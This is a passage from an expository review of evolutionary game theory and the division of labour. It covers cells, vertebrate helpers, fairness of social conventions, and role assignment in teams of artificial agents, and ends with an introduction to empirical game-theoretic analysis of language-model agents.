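They propose experiments on mixtures of helper and reproductive cells to distinguish the three routes. To test whether returns accelerate, researchers would vary the helpers' cooperation over at least three levels and, separately, the reproductives' fecundity. If cooperation by one kind of cell benefits the group more than the same increase by the other, the route is differences between individuals. To detect reciprocal specialisation, researchers would vary both roles at once and look for a combination that outperforms uniform cooperation.

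### Helpers that change tasks with age

Most vertebrates that help others breed can later breed themselves, so their interests differ more than those of identical cells. In *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates*, García-Ruiz and Rubenstein simulated 5,000 territories, each with one breeder and any number of helpers. Helpers either defend the young, which lowers their own chance of survival, or do work such as feeding, which lowers their chance of becoming the next breeder. For a given amount of help, the breeder produces the most young when the group does similar amounts of both kinds of work.

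Selection acts on individuals here too. Helpers may gain by helping relatives reproduce, and they may also survive better because help makes the group larger. To separate these effects, García-Ruiz and Rubenstein removed the survival benefit of large groups in one version of the model and swapped newborns between groups in another, so that helpers were unrelated to the young they raised.

When only kinship mattered, most young animals left and defence rarely evolved. When only group size mattered, both tasks could evolve in harsh environments, where mortality was high, but no help evolved in benign ones. The division of labour was most stable when kinship and group size both mattered. Helpers inherited a rule for changing tasks as their dominance rose with age, rather than specialising for life, so rank served as a label for dividing the tasks. They moved from work to defence as they aged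 in benign environments, and from defence to work in harsh ones.

García-Ruiz and Rubenstein concluded that the benefits of living in larger groups drive the division of labour in vertebrates more than kinship does. They point to naked mole-rats, which live in sheltered burrows and move from digging and foraging to guarding as they grow older. In the cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher*, which faces many predators, the change goes the other way. Smaller helpers do more to defend the breeding shelter against egg predators, and larger ones do more to maintain the territory. Both cases match the predicted direction, but they do not test whether kinship or group size caused it.

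The journal's reviewers raised several objections to the conclusion. One argued that the model left kin selection little scope because work and defence bring the same kind of benefit and differ mainly in their costs, so neither makes the other more valuable. The reviewer also thought the simulations covered too narrow a range of costs and doubted that the model contained two separate tasks. Another reviewer noted in an earlier round that ten units of work with no defence still counted as about five units of help, even though plenty of food is of little use to young that predators eat. This reviewer also questioned the assumption that animals outside groups avoid the costs of work and so have an advantage in competing for breeding positions.

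García-Ruiz and Rubenstein replied that lower defence costs and smaller benefits of group size had not changed their main conclusion. They also tested a version in which breeders gained from help only if the group did both tasks. With kinship as the only benefit, a division of labour then evolved in some environments, but only when help raised the breeder's productivity ten times as much as in the main model. The final editorial assessment called the findings solid within the model but only partial support for the broader claim about vertebrates. That seems right, because although the simulations show that unrelated helpers can evolve different roles when larger groups survive better, kinship might matter more in a model where food and protection are each of little use without the other.

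## Whether a stable division of labour is efficient or fair

In a stable division of labour, no agent gains by changing tasks alone. The agents may still earn less than they could, or share the gains unequally. The two-task game has three arrangements to compare:

| Arrangement | Share doing A | Average payoff | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS without labels | 60 per cent | 2.6 | Yes |
| Best mixture without labels | 40 per cent | 2.8 | No |
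| Tasks assigned by a label | 50 per cent | 4 (5 for A, 3 for B) | Yes |

### Why too many agents do A

If a share *x* of the population does A, the average payoff is 2 + 4*x* − 5*x*², which is highest when 40 per cent do A. But agents doing A then earn 3.4 and those doing B earn only 2.4, so agents switch to A until everyone earns 2.6.

An agent that switches from B to A ignores the effect on its partner. A partner doing A earns 1 instead of 5, while a partner doing B earns 3 instead of 2. The partner's payoff therefore changes by 1 − 5*x* on average, and the agent's own by 3 − 5*x*. When half the population does A, the agent gains 0.5 and its partner loses 1.5. The two changes cancel out when 40 per cent of the population does A, but agents keep switching until their own gain reaches zero, at 60 per cent.

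A transfer can correct this. Suppose that whenever two partners split the tasks, the A-doer gives 1 to the B-doer, so that both earn 4. The average payoff of every mixture stays the same, but A-doers now earn 4 − 3*x* and B-doers earn 2 + 2*x*. These payoffs are equal when 40 per cent of the population does A, so the ESS is now the best mixture. The share of pairs that split the tasks is still 48 per cent, so the improvement comes from having fewer pairs of A-doers, who earn 1 each, and more pairs of B-doers, who earn 2 each.

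Agents earn much more with a label. Even those doing B earn 3, which is more than anyone averages in the best unlabelled mixture. Order of arrival and membership of a permanent group are equally efficient labels, but only order of arrival gives everyone the same average payoff. With permanent groups, members of one group always earn 5 and members of the other always earn 3.

The review of O'Connor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that taking turns would remove such inequality, but that people often gain by specialising in one role. If changing tasks lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 per encounter, for instance, agents who take turns average only 3.5, so permanent groups are more efficient. The group that always does B would still prefer taking turns.

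### When partners always earn the same

With the transfer, the two-task game becomes a common-payoff game, and the ESSs of such two-player games are the strict local maxima of the average payoff. To prove this, let *z* be the mixture halfway between *x* and another strategy *y*. Since partners always earn the same, *u*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*y*, *x*), and multiplying out gives

*u*(*x*, *z*) − *u*(*z*, *z*) = ¼[*u*(*x*, *x*) − *u*(*y*, *y*)].

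If the left side is positive for every *z* close to *x*, *x* is locally superior and therefore an ESS. If the right side is positive for every *y* close to *x*, a population playing *x* earns more than a population playing any similar strategy. The two sides are equal, so each condition implies the other.

Replicator dynamics never lowers this average, because any change in the shares affects it equally through the agents' own payoffs and through their partners'. The average *φ* rises at the rate

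2 Σ *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *φ*)²,

which is positive unless all strategies in use earn the same. Biologists call a version of this result the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that the population takes the steepest path uphill, if one measures distance in a way that gives more weight to changes in rare strategies. According to *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, the average payoff also rises in common-payoff games with more than two players. Without common payoffs it can fall. In the original two-task game, a population that starts at 40 per cent A moves to 60 per cent and loses 0.2 on average.

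As in the left–right game, a population can get stuck at a local maximum. Suppose an old production method has tasks A and B and a new one has tasks C and D. Two agents earn 4 each if they split the old tasks, 6 each if they split the new ones, and nothing otherwise. Agents earn an average of 2 if the population divides evenly between A and B, and 3 if it divides evenly between C and D. Both states are stable. If the users of each method divide its tasks evenly, the new method spreads only once more than 40 per cent of agents use it.

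Signals can sometimes help a population switch from the worse method to the better one. Mutants might send a signal that nobody else sends, use the better method with partners who send it too, and use the worse one with everyone else. They would earn as much as residents when they met residents and more when they met each other, so they would spread. Arthur Robson called this a secret handshake in 1990. It fails if the residents already send every signal at random, because the mutants then cannot recognise each other.

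### How often equal groups become unequal

Even when agents work together without waste, one group may do more of the work or get less of the reward. *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) studies this with a two-stage game. Two partners first choose whether to shirk, work or toil, which leaves each with free time worth 6, 5 or 4 respectively. Their joint project fails if both shirk, or if one shirks and the other only works. If it succeeds, it produces 10 units, and each partner then demands 4, 5 or 6 of them. If the demands add up to more than 10, neither partner gets any.

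Cochran and O'Connor call an outcome equitable if equal contributions bring equal rewards and larger contributions bring larger ones. They simulated two identical groups that started with random mixtures of strategies and whose members copied successful members of their own group. In a second version, members could adjust their demands to their partner's contribution.

| Convention between the groups | Payoffs | Frequency | With adjustable demands |
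|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, equal shares | 10 and 10 | 20.0% | 31.4% |
| One shirks and gets less, the other toils and gets more | 10 and 10 | 11.4% | 3.0% |
| One shirks, the other toils, equal shares | 11 and 9 | 33.4% | 46.2% |
| Both work, unequal shares | 11 and 9 | 16.6% | 4.3% |
| One shirks and gets more, the other toils and gets less | 12 and 8 | 18.6% | 5.8% |

The payoffs add up to 20 in every row, so there is no efficiency reason to expect a fair outcome. Only the first two conventions are equitable, so about 69 per cent of runs in the first version ended in inequity. Adjustable demands reduced this to 56 per cent. In the remaining 9 per cent of runs with adjustable demands, one group contained both light and heavy contributors, and the other demanded less from those who contributed more. Cochran and O'Connor count these among the more equitable outcomes.

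These percentages depend on the choice of strategies and starting points, so they do not estimate how often real societies become unfair. The game has nine equilibria if those favouring different groups are counted separately, and three of the nine are equitable. Picking one at random would produce inequity 67 per cent of the time, almost the same as in the simulations. The result is therefore largely due to there being more unfair ways than fair ones to divide work and reward.

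The general pattern held under several changes to the model. Even when the project was worth 400, only 44 per cent of runs were equitable. In another model, people remembered their partners' recent behaviour and chose the best reply to it. With a population of 10 and memories of 10 encounters, about half the runs were equitable, and larger populations settled more often on equal work and equal shares.

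Removing the groups made a much bigger difference. In a single population, everyone worked and demanded half in 60 per cent of runs. In another 27 per cent, everyone demanded half but some shirked and others toiled. Without visible groups, equal work and equal demands are the only way to ensure that every pair succeeds without wasting effort. With visible groups, a rule such as "members of group 1 do less" works just as well. Rewards could also depend on contributions, but group membership can determine them just as reliably.

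### How specialised groups become stratified

Henrich and Boyd (2008), in *Division of Labor, Economic Specialization, and the Evolution of Social Stratification*, asked when whole groups come to have different incomes. In their model, two people with different skills produce a surplus *G*. The one with skill H, such as metalworking, gets a share *γ* of at least half, and the one with skill L, such as herding, gets the rest. Two people with the same skill produce no surplus. The population has two groups, and people learn mostly from successful members of their own group. The mixing rate *m* measures how often people or ideas move between the groups.

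Suppose that people trade only with members of the other group. A small difference between the groups then grows through specialisation at the rate *βGγ*(1 − *γ*), where *β* measures how strongly payoffs influence learning. Mixing reduces the difference at the rate 2*m*. The groups therefore become stratified, with most people in one using H and most people in the other using L, if

*βGγ*(1 − *γ*) > 2*m*.

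Otherwise, the same share *γ* of each group uses H and everyone earns the same on average.

A larger surplus makes stratification more likely. A more equal split between trading partners does too, because *γ*(1 − *γ*) is highest when *γ* is one half. With *G* = 50 and *β* = 0.01, stratification persists at mixing rates below 5.25 per cent if H-users get 70 per cent of the surplus, but only below 2.25 per cent if they get 90 per cent. Henrich and Boyd use the model to interpret the occupational castes of Pakistan's Swat Valley, whose members live side by side and depend on each other's trades but marry within their own caste.

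Specialisation can benefit the poorer group. With *G* = 50 and *γ* = 0.7, each person gets 10.5 from the surplus on average if the groups are alike. If the groups specialise completely, members of one get 35 and members of the other get 15. A label that assigned the skills afresh at each encounter would give everyone 25, but only if people could master both skills. Henrich and Boyd expect richer societies to displace poorer ones or be imitated by them. In the long run, this competition should favour specialised groups that share the surplus equally.

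### Why the worse-off group does not change

In the two-task game, a member of the B group who alone switches to A earns 1 instead of 3. *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism* (Bright, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to wages. If employers expect to pay Black workers less, a Black worker who alone insists on more will often fail to reach an agreement. In Henrich and Boyd's model, switching also fails to spread because people compare themselves mainly with their own group. The few people in the poorer group who adopt H find too few trading partners who use L, so others have little reason to copy them.

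People in the worse-off group could escape an unequal division if they were able to join the better-off group. Bright and colleagues simulated two groups of 20 agents that bargained over a resource and sometimes settled on unequal shares. Discrimination disappeared when agents had even a 1 per cent chance of imitating someone from the other group, including that person's label. Bright and colleagues argue that race has supported unequal economic systems so effectively because it is easy to see, hard to change and inherited.

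Members of the worse-off group could also refuse together to do B. If more than 60 per cent of them did A, the other group would do better by switching to B. But until the other group switched, everyone who refused would earn 1 instead of 3, while those who still did B would earn 3.

### Group size and learning speed

Two groups may adapt to each other at different speeds. If people meet at random and a tenth of them belong to a minority, minority members have nine tenths of their encounters with the majority, while majority members have only a tenth of theirs with the minority. Minority members therefore learn faster how to deal with the other group. If the majority sometimes makes aggressive demands, the minority may learn to give way before the majority learns to moderate its demands. O'Connor calls an advantage to the slower group the Red King effect and an advantage to the faster group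 the Red Queen effect.

Both can occur in the two-task game. Suppose one group learns twice as fast as the other. If 90 per cent of each group does A at first, the faster group abandons A first and ends up doing B. If only 10 per cent of each does A at first, the faster group takes up A before the other can.

*The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) describes a model in which the more powerful side loses in this way. When senior researchers are expected to contribute more to a joint paper than junior ones, they lose more if the collaboration fails. They therefore adapt faster and tend to accept a rule that ignores contributions when ordering authors, even if this means they are not listed first.

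### Force, bargaining and protest

The review of O'Connor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers the objection that such models are "inappropriately bloodless" because they leave out the violence, terror and greed that helped to create real hierarchies, and seem to relieve oppressors of responsibility. The review replies that the models show how unfairness could arise, and do not claim to give a full history. Violence can reinforce an unfair convention, and people who exploit one are still responsible for doing so. This is a good defence of the models as explanations of what is possible, but we still need historical evidence to know whether a particular hierarchy arose without force.

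The models can include unequal bargaining power by changing what each side gets if they fail to agree. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, explains an argument of this kind by the political scientist Jack Knight. Where women risked poverty or violence if they disagreed with men, both sides knew women had more to lose, so many separate disputes produced norms that favoured men. Such norms can last even if they reduce the total gains.

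In the two-task game, we can represent this power by raising what members of the A group earn when both partners do A. If they earn 2 instead of 1, more than 75 per cent of the B group, rather than 60 per cent, must refuse before the A group gives way. If they earn 3, B is never the better choice for them, however many of the B group refuse. The model does not explain where this advantage comes from, since it includes violence and law only as numbers in the payoff table.

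Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, added protest to the standard model, in which people depart from a convention only by mistake. They assumed instead that people mostly do so on purpose, by acting as they would under a convention that is better for their group. They cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which participants departed from their best reply about 2 per cent of the time when it was also the option they preferred, and about 21 per cent when it was not.

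For example, suppose that an unequal contract pays a poor person 1 and a rich person 3, an equal contract pays each 2.5, and failure to agree pays nothing. The equal contract therefore pays more in total. With 10 rich people and 20 poor ones, at least 11 of the poor must insist on the equal contract before the rich do better by accepting it, but only 8 of the rich must insist on the unequal contract before the poor do better by accepting that. If each person is equally likely to protest and decides independently, the unequal contract will last longer. With 10 people in each group, the equal contract would last longer, because 6 of the poor could end the unequal contract, while it would still take 8 of the rich to end the equal one.

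The poor are thus at a disadvantage in this model because they are numerous, since a large group is less likely to have enough protesters at the same moment by chance. In the published version, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024) found that a convention of low wages set by powerful employers can withstand uncoordinated resistance by workers in the same way. The result depends on people protesting independently, whereas unions and political movements exist to coordinate them. Bright and colleagues likewise expect moral persuasion alone to achieve little, and recommend making it easier for disadvantaged people to organise and bargain together.

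## Stable role assignments in teams of artificial agents

Developers often give every member of a team of artificial agents the same policy, which is a rule that turns an agent's observations into probabilities of taking each action. The agents may be copies of one program or pool their experience to train one set of parameters. Sharing a policy also leaves far fewer possibilities to search. But two copies that observe the same thing choose with the same probabilities, like agents in a population without labels. In the two-task game, the best shared policy therefore averages 2.8, compared with 4 for a pair that splits the tasks.

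### Two taxis with one policy

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, use the example of two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both go to the same group. Suppose the first taxi serves the work group with probability ½ + *a* and the second with probability ½ + *b*. The expected payoff is then

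1.5 − 2*ab*.

If both taxis toss a fair coin, the team earns 1.5. If they change their probabilities of choosing work from one half by *a* and *b*, the team earns 1.5 − 2*ab*. Changing only one probability leaves the payoff the same, so tossing a coin is a Nash equilibrium. If both taxis change by the same amount, as they must under a shared policy, the payoff falls by 2*a*², so tossing a coin is the best shared policy. But if one taxi shifts towards work and the other towards home, the payoff rises. A shift of 0.1 each way raises it to 1.52, and a complete split raises it to 2.

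Emmons and colleagues proved that in a common-payoff game every local optimum among shared policies is a Nash equilibrium. A local optimum only has to withstand small changes that all agents make together, whereas a Nash equilibrium has to withstand any change, however large, by one agent. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that one agent could raise the team's payoff by switching to a certain action.
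2. Let all *n* agents move a small probability *p* to that action instead. The chance that exactly one agent's action changes is about *np*, and the chance that several change is at most *n*(*n* − 1)*p*²/2.
3. If one agent's action changes, the team gains on average, by the first step. If several change, the team may lose heavily, but this becomes too rare to matter as *p* shrinks. With ten agents and *p* = 0.001, the two chances are about 1 per cent and less than 0.005 per cent.
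4. The shared change therefore raises the payoff, so the original policy was not a local optimum.

A shared policy can be a Nash equilibrium without being the best one. Suppose each group is large enough to need two taxis, and the team earns 1 if both taxis go to the same group and 0 otherwise. Tossing a coin is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is now the worst shared policy.

The theorem requires that agents can move a little probability onto any single action. A robot that draws its steering angle from a bell curve can't do this. But the agents' payoffs don't have to match exactly. If each agent's payoff is within *ε* of the common one, no agent can gain more than 2*ε* by changing alone.

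This means that once training has reached a local optimum, developers have to change at least two agents together to improve the team.

### When the best shared policy is unstable

In the taxi game, the best shared policy is no longer a local optimum once the two taxis can change their policies in different ways. Emmons and colleagues showed that, in any non-degenerate game, the best shared policy remains a local optimum under such changes if it is deterministic, but not if any agent randomises.

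A game is non-degenerate if every deterministic equilibrium has at most one agent that is indifferent between its action and another, and every mixed equilibrium has at least one agent whose choice matters once the other agents' actions are known. In a degenerate game, even a deterministic policy can be unstable. Suppose two agents earn 1 whenever either does *a*, 1.1 if one does *b* and the other *c*, and −10 if both do *b* or both do *c*. Always doing *a* is the best shared policy, but the pair earns more on average if one agent shifts slightly towards *b* and the other towards *c*.

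A deterministic shared policy can be stable even when a better division of labour exists. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all do *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one does *b* and the rest do *c*, and nothing otherwise. The best shared policy for reaching the second outcome chooses *b* a tenth of the time and *c* otherwise, but then exactly one robot does *b* in only 39 per cent of attempts. The team is better off if everyone does *a*, and no small change to the shared policy improves on that.

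To find out how often the best shared policy is mixed, Emmons and colleagues generated random common-payoff games with two to five agents and two to five actions, 100 for each combination. They searched each game 20 times, using replicator dynamics for half the searches and a standard optimisation algorithm for the other half. The best policy they found was mixed in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the number of agents and actions. With two agents and two actions, the best policy is mixed whenever the payoff is higher if the agents choose different actions than if they both choose the same one, whichever action that is. This should happen in a third of such games, and they found it in 36 of 100. In games built so that the highest payoffs always came from all agents choosing the same action, the best policy was never mixed.

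These figures are for games with randomly drawn payoffs, so they do not measure how often real teams have this problem. The problem is probably more common in teams whose members need to do different tasks than in random games.

The instability can cause large losses. Emmons and colleagues changed the payoffs in the unstable games by a tiny amount, chosen to do the most harm, and then let all agents switch to their best replies at once. The average loss was between 56 and 90 per cent of the payoff, depending on the size of the game. In the taxi game, if both taxis come to assign a very slightly higher value to the work group, both will drive to work and the team will earn 1 instead of 1.5.

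### How a local optimum differs from an ESS

In common-payoff games for two agents, the ESSs are the strict local maxima of the average payoff, so tossing a coin is an ESS of the taxi game. Emmons and colleagues do not require a local optimum to be strict. If the team earned 1 whatever the taxis did, every shared policy would be a local optimum but none would be an ESS, because mutants would always earn as much as residents.

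Without a common payoff, the two concepts can lead to different policies. In the original two-task game, for example, the average payoff is highest at 40 per cent A, but the ESS is 60 per cent A.

The two concepts also assume different patterns of interaction. In a large population, mutants that favour work and mutants that favour home mostly meet residents, so they can't benefit from complementing each other. Two taxis that work together every day always meet each other. If each taxi learns separately, the pair behaves like two populations that play only against each other, and any small difference between them grows until they specialise. A fixed pair of separate learners may therefore not keep to a mixture even if it is an ESS.

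### Position and private information as labels

Identical agents can still differ in where they are or what they know. Emmons and colleagues describe four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. Guests at each corner can reach the butler there and the two at neighbouring corners. The team scores 2 for each group of guests that can get both food and drink, 1 for each group that can get only drink, and 0 for each group that can get no drink.

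If all four butlers share a policy, each does best by holding food about 41 per cent of the time, and the team earns 6.63 on average. If only butlers at opposite corners have to share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, which earns the maximum of 8. The theorem covers both cases because it applies to any set of agents that the game treats alike.

Private information helps too, but less. In another example, two robots want a resource that only one of them can use. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need. The two levels of need are equally likely, and each robot knows only its own. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. The best shared policy is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive one time in six when need is high. Emmons and colleagues put the team's average payoff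 at 4.28, but this must be an arithmetic error, because two robots that are always cautious earn 5. With their payoffs, the policy earns 5.04. The team would earn 5.25 if one particular robot were aggressive whenever its need was high and the other were always cautious, but this requires a label that tells them apart.

### Ten agents and ten lanes

The lack of labels does more harm as the number of roles grows. *Position* (Lee, Sathish and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which *N* identical agents each choose one of *N* lanes. An agent alone in its lane adds 1 to the team's reward, and an agent that shares a lane subtracts *c*. Any assignment of one agent to each lane is optimal and earns *N*.

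Lee and colleagues proved that the only symmetric equilibrium is to choose every lane with equal probability. An agent then avoids a collision only if none of the other *N* − 1 agents picks its lane, which happens with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^(*N* − 1). As *N* grows, this approaches 1/*e*, so the probability of a collision approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.632.

| Agents and lanes | Chance that an agent collides | Average reward per agent if *c* = 1 |
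|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 57.8% | −0.16 |
| 10 | 61.3% | −0.23 |
| Very many | 63.2% | −0.26 |

With perfect coordination, the reward per agent would be 1 in every row. More lanes do not solve the problem, because the number of competitors rises with the number of lanes. In a large team, the average reward is negative whenever *c* exceeds about 0.58.

Lee and colleagues argue that further training cannot close this gap. Their argument is supported by Emmons and colleagues' theorem that the best shared policy must be a Nash equilibrium. The only symmetric equilibrium is to choose lanes uniformly at random, so no shared policy can do better than that in a single round with identical observations.

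The result depends heavily on those conditions. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, agents with identity numbers can learn that agent 1 takes lane 1 and agent 2 takes lane 2. If the game is repeated, memory can replace the label. For example, two agents can choose at random until they land in different lanes and then stay there, which takes two rounds on average. Both follow the same policy, but they can keep to different lanes because each remembers a different choice. A collision rate of 63 per cent is therefore a reason to give agents a label or memory, but not necessarily a central coordinator.

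### Fixed roles or coordination at run time

The argument for a coordinator is that conditions can change while a team works. The usual approach, centralised training with decentralised execution, gives agents information about the whole team while they learn but not while they work. Lee and colleagues propose keeping a coordinator that observes the whole team and occasionally sends each agent a role or goal, while the agents choose their own detailed actions. This coordinator is much like the device in a correlated equilibrium, except that it can change its instructions as conditions change.

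They illustrate this with four agents over 200 steps. A hidden rule determines which lane each agent should use and changes every 25 steps, so fixed roles become outdated at the first change. The agents cannot observe the rule, but the coordinator observes it and sends new assignments every *k* steps. If *k* is 10, the assignments are out of date for 20 steps in total. If *k* is 50, every second rule is replaced before the team receives assignments for it, so the team has the wrong assignments half the time.

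If the coordinator fails, agents continue to follow their last instructions. In one setting that Lee and colleagues tested, losing the coordinator reduced the total reward from 670 to 432. Teams that had received less frequent instructions lost a smaller proportion of their reward.

The example shows that agents cannot respond to information they never receive. Its design almost guarantees this result, because the coordinator knows the correct assignment without error or delay and the agents have no other way to learn it. A more informative test would let agents infer a change from their own rewards and would give the coordinator late or incomplete data. Lee and colleagues list imperfect monitoring and unreliable signals among the problems they leave open, and their proposal offers no protection if an attacker corrupts the coordinator.

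They also consider whether agents could instead coordinate by messaging each other, but object that learned messages often work only among the agents that learned them, and that each agent may have to process messages from all the others. These are good practical reasons for a coordinator, but they do not show that one is necessary. The proposal makes most sense where a central system already monitors the team. In many warehouses, for example, robots report to a fleet controller that assigns orders and routes, while each robot handles its own movements.

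### Roles from noisy signals

Agents may also create their own labels by acting. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, models a large population in which pairs play a complementary game. Each agent can Go or Defer:

| | Other agent Goes | Other agent Defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent Goes** | −1 | 6 |
| **Agent Defers** | 2 | 3 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each agent plays Go half the time and earns 2.5 on average. If a signal always assigns one agent to Go and the other to Defer, they earn an average of 4.

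The signal comes from the agents' past behaviour. Each agent has a status that rises when it Goes, falls when it Defers and gradually returns to zero. When two agents meet, each observes the difference between their statuses with some random error, then Goes if its own status seems higher and Defers if it seems lower. An agent that happens to Go a few times is therefore more likely to Go again.

Whether such accidents turn into lasting roles depends on the loop gain, which measures how strongly a small difference in status reinforces itself. For a single kind of encounter, in suitable units, it is

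*Λ* = *βg*(1 − *ρ*)/*γ*.

Here *β* measures how strongly actions affect status, *γ* is the rate at which status fades, *g* measures how strongly a small difference in status affects an agent's action, and *ρ* is the correlation between the statuses of agents who meet. When statuses are near zero, each changes at a rate of −*γ*(1 − *Λ*) times its current value, plus random noise. Differences in status therefore fade if *Λ* is below 1, but if *Λ* is above 1 they grow until the population splits into agents that mostly Go and agents that mostly Defer.

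If the random error has a standard deviation of 1 and agents observe each other once per meeting, *g* is about 0.80. With random matching, roles then emerge if *β* is more than 1.25 times *γ*. With four observations per meeting, the threshold falls to 0.63 times *γ*. Pairing the highest-status agents with the lowest halves either threshold. If agents always meet others of the same status, *ρ* is 1 and roles cannot emerge, because there is no difference in status to observe.

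Puelma Touzel also simulated 2,500 agents that met at random in three kinds of encounter. As *β* increased, roles appeared in one kind of encounter after another, at about the predicted thresholds. The theory also predicts that the variance of status below the threshold is proportional to 1/(1 − *Λ*), so a rise in variance warns that the threshold is near. At a loop gain (*Λ*) of 0.9, the variance is ten times what it would be without feedback.

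These results come from theory and simulation, with no experimental data. The model assumes that agents display their status truthfully and follow the signal from the start. The payoffs do not appear in the formula for *Λ*, so the threshold predicts when signal-following produces roles but not whether agents would learn to follow the signal.

In the Go–Defer game, following a meaningless signal does not lower an agent's payoff, because it makes agents Go half the time, as the mixed equilibrium requires. In the two-task game, it would make agents do A half the time, and an agent that ignored the signal and always did A would earn 3 instead of an average of 2.75. Puelma Touzel considers the exact payoffs inessential. They are inessential to the threshold, but they could affect whether a population reaches it.

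If the model is right, whoever runs a platform for AI agents could cause them to specialise just by matching them differently or making their past behaviour easier to see. Tests of individual agents would not reveal the specialisation, because no agent's abilities would have changed.

### Steering a team of robots

Sometimes a team only needs the right number of agents on each task, regardless of which agents they are. Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin (2024), in *Adaptive bias for dissensus in nonlinear opinion dynamics*, developed a method for this after a field experiment in which robots divided themselves between searching for simulated algae blooms and sampling the ones they had found. The engineers had tuned the split by hand for that experiment.

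Each robot has an "opinion", a number that is positive if the robot prefers the first task and negative if it prefers the second. Three influences change this number: a pull towards zero, a push away from the opinions of neighbouring robots, and a bias that is the same for all robots. The push makes neighbours prefer different tasks, so the team divides between the two. Raising the bias moves all opinions upwards, and the robots whose negative opinions are closest to zero switch to the first task first.

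Precise control requires the robots' opinions to cross zero one at a time, and whether they do depends on which robots can communicate with each other. If four robots form a line, those in the middle develop stronger opinions than those at the ends. Without bias, the team splits two and two. As the bias rises, the end robot on the second task switches first, followed by the middle one. If the four robots form a ring, opposite robots have identical opinions and switch together, so the team cannot split three and one. The method's conditions also fail if all four robots communicate with each other, because only their positions in the network can distinguish them, and those positions are then equivalent.

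Each robot estimates the payoffs from the team's average reward, then uses the replicator equation to calculate the equilibrium share, which is the team's target. The robots then adjust the bias until the team is within one robot of that share, and they need information only from their neighbours. The average reward depends on three unknown payoffs, so the robots must observe at least three different splits to estimate them. A team that keeps to one split therefore can't learn whether the best split has changed.

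Paine and colleagues proved that the bias can produce any desired split in a simplified, linear version of the opinion model, and conjectured that the same is true of the full version. As the robots move, their network and the best bias change, so individual robots may switch tasks even while the share of robots on each task stays the same. This flexibility is deliberate and suits tasks that all the robots can do equally well. If switching takes a lot of time or energy, or robots get better with practice, a fixed assignment or a coordinator would be better.

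### How many agents of each kind

All these teams have a fixed number of members. Garnier (2026), in *Agentic Hives*, asks how many agents of each kind a system should run if it can create and delete them. In this model, agents belong to families such as perception or reasoning, and a central program divides computing resources among the families. If family *j* has *N*ⱼ members, its size changes at the rate

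d*N*ⱼ/d*t* = *V*ⱼ*N*ⱼ,

where *V*ⱼ is the benefit of one more member minus the cost of running it. Converting numbers into shares gives the replicator equation, with *V*ⱼ as the payoff.

In what Garnier calls a Hive Equilibrium, the program divides resources optimally, the total cost is within budget, *V*ⱼ is zero for every family in use, and no unused family would have a positive *V*ⱼ. The last condition makes a Hive Equilibrium similar to a Nash equilibrium, because it rules out states that persist only because a useful family is missing. The definition does not require the system to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, so a Hive Equilibrium need not be evolutionarily stable, and Garnier tests for stability separately.

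The paper's main claims are that every Hive Equilibrium is efficient if families affect each other only weakly, and that stronger effects can produce several equilibria or endless cycles in family sizes. The proofs use *V*ⱼ in two incompatible ways. The efficiency proof treats it as the full effect of an extra agent on the system's welfare. Welfare then rises at the rate Σ *V*ⱼ²*N*ⱼ, which is never negative, so family sizes could not cycle. Garnier's explicit formula for *V*ⱼ, however, leaves out an agent's effects on other families. This allows cycles, but it also makes the equilibrium generally inefficient, for the same reason that too many agents do A in the two-task game.

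The numerical examples have a more serious problem. They measure the benefit of each family's output by its logarithm, and under Garnier's formula this gives

*V*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ*η*ⱼ/*N*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is the importance of the family's output, *η*ⱼ measures how output grows with family size, and *c*ⱼ is the cost of an agent. Nothing in this equation depends on other families or on computing resources. Each family therefore has exactly one equilibrium size, *w*ⱼ*η*ⱼ/*c*ⱼ.

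With the values in the first example, the three sizes are 0.245, 0.28 and 0.175, whereas Garnier reports 4.2, 5.1 and 3.7. The equations also cannot produce the reported cycles and multiple equilibria, or the example in which 50 per cent more graphics processors make one family grow by 58 per cent. A different measure of benefit would let families affect each other, so the general approach may still be useful, but these examples do not support it.

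Even a corrected model would only determine the size of each family, not which agents belong to it.

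## Replicator analysis of language-model agents

The payoff tables in the earlier sections were given. When language-model agents trade, negotiate or share out work, nobody knows the payoffs in advance, so researchers let the agents play each other, measure the payoffs, and run replicator dynamics on the resulting table. The value of the result depends on how accurate the table is and on whether some real-world process makes agents with higher payoffs more common.

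### From games to a payoff table

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a few types of agent. A type can be a model, a prompt or a combination of the two.
2. Let every type play every type many times, including itself, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat each type as a pure strategy and apply the replicator equation.
4. Find the rest points and classify each one as a sink (asymptotically stable), a source, which repels in every direction, or a saddle.

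William Walsh, Rajarshi Das, Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart took this approach in 2002 to study computer programs that set prices and traded in auctions. Such games have too many moves to analyse fully, so the team treated each program as a single strategy. Researchers now call the approach empirical game-theoretic analysis.

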